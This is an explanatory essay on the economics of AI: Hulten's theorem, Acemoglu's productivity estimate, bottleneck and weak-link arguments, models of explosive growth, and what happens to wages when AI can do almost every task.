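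Hulten's theorem is a useful check on more elaborate models. In Huang's model, one more AI-using firm per thousand raises national output by 2.3 to 5.5 percent. If AI cuts these firms' costs by 27 percent, their sales would have to equal about 8.5 percent of national output for the theorem to give even a 2.3 percent gain, and that is a large share for one firm in a thousand. Extra investment could explain some of the difference, but the size of the model's national effects seems doubtful.

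### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

The best-known application to AI is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, over ten years. The calculation has three inputs:

- AI can affect tasks that make up about 20 percent of the economy.
- Using AI will be profitable within ten years in 23 percent of them, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
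- AI cuts the cost of these tasks by 14.4 percent on average.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu considers even that too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Assuming smaller savings on harder tasks, he gets 0.53 percent.

All three inputs reflect AI as it was around 2023. The exposure figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, the 23 percent figure from a study of computer vision, and the cost-saving estimate from early experiments with writing and customer-service tools. The formula multiplies these inputs, so errors in them compound. If each input were twice as large, the result would be eight times as large, or 5.3 percent.

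Korinek and colleagues' 2026 scenarios provide newer inputs for the same formula. In their "substantial" scenario, AI takes part in 12 percent of people's work by 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by 36 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so this work makes up 7.2 percent of the economy. The implied TFP gain is about 2.6 percent, nearly four times Acemoglu's figure in less than half the time. GDP rises by 8.3 percent in that scenario, mostly because firms also invest in more capital, which TFP excludes by definition.

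### What changes when the improvement is large

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it can go wrong for large improvements. A small model shows by how much. Labour is the only input, and AI improves tasks that account for 10 percent of costs. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, which makes them complements: more of one task makes up only poorly for less of another. AI multiplies the productivity of the affected tasks by A. If output was 1 before, then

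- Hulten's formula in logarithms gives output of A^0.1
- if no worker changes tasks, output is 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/A)
- if workers move to wherever they are most useful, output is 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/√A)²

| Gain in total output | 10% improvement (A = 1.1) | Tenfold improvement (A = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's formula | 0.96% | 26% |
| No reallocation | 0.92% | 10% |
| Full reallocation | 0.94% | 15% |

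The three answers differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point for the 10 percent improvement, so an economist could safely ignore all adjustment. They differ widely for the tenfold improvement. If workers can't move, the economy gets ten times as much of the improved tasks and no more of anything else, which isn't worth much when tasks are complements, and the gain is 10 percent. If they can move, two-thirds of the workers in the improved tasks switch to the others, and the gain rises to 15 percent.

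Hulten's formula gives 26 percent because it keeps the improved tasks' share of spending at 10 percent. In the model, that share falls to 3.4 percent as the tasks become cheap. The formula is correct for each small step if the share is updated each time. The average share over the whole improvement is 6.2 percent, and using it instead of 10 percent gives the right answer of 15 percent. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) proved in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that, in general, the first correction to Hulten's theorem depends on how an activity's share of spending changes as its productivity changes.

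The correction can also be upward. If tasks were easy to substitute, with a σ of 2, people would spend more on the improved tasks as they became cheaper, and the tenfold improvement would raise output by 90 percent. The full general equilibrium gain can therefore be larger or smaller than Hulten's formula implies, and for large improvements an economist needs to know σ to tell which.

The forecasts above are much closer to the small case. With Acemoglu's inputs and a σ of 0.5, full reallocation gives 0.69 percent instead of 0.66. With Korinek and colleagues' inputs, it gives about 2.9 percent instead of 2.6. Both results are slightly higher because the simple multiplication uses the percentage cut in costs, which is smaller than the equivalent rise in productivity. A 36 percent cut in costs is a 56 percent rise in productivity. The two forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how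 many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save, so better modelling of how markets adjust would barely bring them closer.

Neither calculation covers the possibility that AI speeds up research and so raises productivity in activities it doesn't perform. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *contra acemoglu on ai*, makes this its main objection to the 0.66 percent figure. It argues that even a moderate change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing power to make discoveries, could double the rate of productivity growth. Hulten's theorem would still apply to each resulting improvement, but there would be many more improvements to count than tasks that AI takes over.

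## Do general equilibrium effects rule out explosive growth from AI?

Explosive growth usually means output rises by 30 percent a year or more, which doubles it in under three years. Some forecasters expect this once AI can do most work, including research. Many economists object that when AI makes some things very cheap, spending and workers shift to whatever is still expensive to produce. The economy's growth rate then depends more and more on the tasks that improve most slowly.

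### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

This shift is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, whose standard example was a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a piece today as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen, or they will leave. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

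Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that automating research could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but that sectors that are hard to improve hold it back. Charles Jones gives an example from research itself in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

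Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, so a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite even with infinite amounts of all the others. As evidence, they cite computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because computing got cheaper faster than people found new uses for it.

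### What happens when some tasks become free

Take again an economy with labour as the only input and a σ of 0.5, but let AI make a share s of equally important tasks completely free. Output is multiplied by

- 1/(1 − s) if the workers who did those tasks don't move to others
- 1/(1 − s)² if they spread out over the remaining tasks

With this σ, output equals 1 divided by the average of 1/y across tasks, where y is the amount of each task. A free task has unlimited y and adds nothing to the average, so making a share s of tasks free lowers the average from 1 to 1 − s. If the workers from those tasks also move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and the average falls to (1 − s)².

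| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.11 | × 1.23 | × 1.16 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 4 | × 2.7 |
| 90% | × 10 | × 100 | × 27 |
| 99% | × 100 | × 10,000 | × 720 |

Bottlenecks cap the gain from partial automation, but the cap can be very high. If it were 100 times current output, an economy could grow by 30 percent a year for more than 17 years before reaching it.

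The table relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that automated tasks need no scarce input, although real AI uses chips and electricity. The second is that workers can move freely between tasks and are just as useful in their new ones. In the 90 percent row, this means that each remaining job has ten times as many workers, including former accountants and programmers.

Jones and Tonetti's illustration gives a much smaller gain. If AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output rises by 18 percent. But that calculation keeps all workers and machines in their current roles, an assumption economists usually criticise in naive estimates. Another third of GDP goes to other labour. If the cognitive workers moved into that work and doubled its labour, the gain would be about 48 percent. Jones and Tonetti do let workers and capital move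 in their long-run simulations.

The table also shows how fast tasks would have to be automated. With σ at 0.5, growth of 30 percent a year requires the set of tasks that people still do to shrink by about 12 percent a year, even if every task becomes free as soon as it is automated. With σ at 0.3, the set has to shrink by 17 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it has shrunk by 1.7 percent a year in US private business since 1950, and that it shrank by 4.2 percent a year in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. Explosive growth would need automation at least seven times as fast as the historical average for US private business.

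### Slow and fast versions of the same model

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts come from a model in which research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it with two sets of numbers.

In the first scenario, AI continues the past trend of automation, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second scenario, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate,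 so the acceleration should already be visible.

If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the slow version, this requirement makes no noticeable difference for 75 years, so the slow growth in this century comes from the pace of automation and from σ, not from permanent bottlenecks.

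Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle case, in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ:

Φ ≈ (annual improvement in people's own productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / annual economic growth

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. For the slow version, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or 0.98, just below that threshold. For the fast version, it is about 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the slow version would increase Φ to 1.3, while halving the automation rate would reduce it to 0.57.

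Neither input is known that precisely. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 partly because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which should be higher than σ, mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They measured the automation rate by having ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. They describe their draft as preliminary and the simulations as speculative.

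Critics mostly dispute the timing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links. But Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, mainly because its author expects earlier automation than Jones assumes.

### Growth models that produce an explosion

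Forecasts of explosive growth also come from models in which capital and the allocation of work adjust. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three possible drivers. First, AI workers can multiply along with other inputs, and more workers produce more ideas, which raise output further. Second, the number of AI workers can grow much faster than the human population. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would raise output sharply. After weighing nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, they find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they don't think anyone can be highly confident of it yet.

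The second driver depends on investment. In an economy where machines do everything, including building more machines,

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − depreciation + improvement in machines

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of output, that a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. With these values and no improvement in machines, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3 percent a year. If machines improved by 10 percent a year, as in the computer industry, growth would start at 13 percent and reach 30 percent after about twelve years. If investment also doubled to 40 percent of output, growth would start at 21 percent and reach 30 percent in less than five years. Machines that could do all human work might well yield more than 40 cents per dollar, which would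 make growth rise faster.

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the AI research group Epoch AI, lets investment respond to what AI can do. Spending on chips and AI research increases the range of tasks AI can perform, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. The model includes several of the economists' objections. Tasks can be bottlenecks, building data centres and factories quickly costs extra, and some inputs, such as land, can't be expanded. Users can choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or never work again.

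*GATE* still leaves out much of general equilibrium. It has no explicit market prices, because a single planner chooses all investment to maximise consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows the future perfectly. Real investors are uncertain about the future, which Epoch AI notes could make them invest less in AI. *GATE* also assumes a fixed set of tasks and a simple pattern of consumer demand.

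*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field, such as software, helps others, such as chip design. Ideas get harder to find, which slows growth. Two feedback loops counter this: better technology makes research more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where output becomes infinite.

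No real economy can reach infinite output, so the six years are better read as the time until the model stops applying. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, which again makes the pace of automation decisive. (The 2026 scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues can't help here, because their model rules out a growth explosion by construction.)

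Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. He studies a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do any human work with enough computing power, or compute. He finds that AGI doesn't necessarily lead to a growth explosion, even when it does all essential research. But he means that output doesn't become infinite. In his model

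growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the value implied by Jones and Tonetti's numbers, and compute grows by 30 percent a year, output grows by 40 percent a year. That is explosive by the usual definition. Restrepo also takes the growth of compute as given, whereas a richer economy could spend more on chips and make compute grow faster.

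How fast compute can grow depends on physical inputs. A commenter on *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that electricity and chips could become scarce, and that redesigning production takes many sequential steps. Byrnes replies that shortages wouldn't last, because AGI could design around a missing component and because brains achieve human-level thinking without rare materials. His argument makes a permanent limit less likely, but a power station still takes years to build, and a few such delays could keep growth well below 30 percent.

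### Wages when AI can do almost everything

Weak links that slow growth also keep wages high if only people can do those tasks. When 90 percent of tasks in the table become free, the other 10 percent still need people, so all income goes to workers and the average wage rises a hundredfold. In Jones and Tonetti's model too, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero if people must always do some tasks, but rises to 100 percent if machines can do them all.

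The usual reassurance about AI that can do every task is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from specialising in whatever they are least bad at. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten contracts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person cooks and the AI drafts.

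The principle guarantees a gain from trade but does not determine how large the wage will be. The essay *on comparative advantage and agi* points out that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Restrepo explains that specialisation breaks down as compute grows. The economy would have ever more contracts and the same number of meals, so the price of a meal would rise until it became profitable to have AI systems cook as well. A person who cooks one meal an hour would then earn what it costs to have AI cook it, which is a tenth of the hourly price of an AI system. That is $50 if the system costs $500 an hour, and 1 cent if it costs 10 cents.

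People might keep doing some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance. Restrepo shows that this work pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise AI would take it over.

Human wages therefore depend on the price of AI labour. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argues that two familiar economic intuitions give opposite predictions about this price. The first is that labour keeps its value as the number of workers grows, because people find new things for them to do. The second is that a manufactured product gets cheaper as demand for it grows, because factories expand. AGI is both labour and a manufactured product. The first intuition implies that its price should stay high and people should keep well-paid work. The second implies that its price should fall to the cost of chips and electricity, which Byrnes guesses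 would be well under 10 cents an hour.

Both intuitions come from experience in which nobody could manufacture workers and no product could invent new uses for itself. Byrnes concludes that if both hold for AGI, factories will rapidly make more of it while AGI rapidly finds more work to do, and the economy will grow by far more than 100 percent a year. That follows only if nothing else the factories need runs short. The argument also doesn't establish what happens to wages, because the price of AI labour depends on whether the supply of AGI grows faster than the work available for it.

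Even a wage of 1 cent an hour might not make people poor. If AI does an hour's cooking for 1 cent, an hour's pay still buys an hour's cooking, and the same is true of anything else that takes only labor. Restrepo proves a general version of this. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole can't earn less than they used to. Particular workers can still lose, and their pay may drop suddenly once AI can do the last task that only they could do.

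The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A meal also needs farmland, and if solar farms and data centres bid up the price of land, 1 cent may buy the cooking but not the flour. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and because total income from wages and land would still rise, though that would do little for people who own no land. Since nearly all income in his model eventually goes to the owners of compute, he suggests paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.
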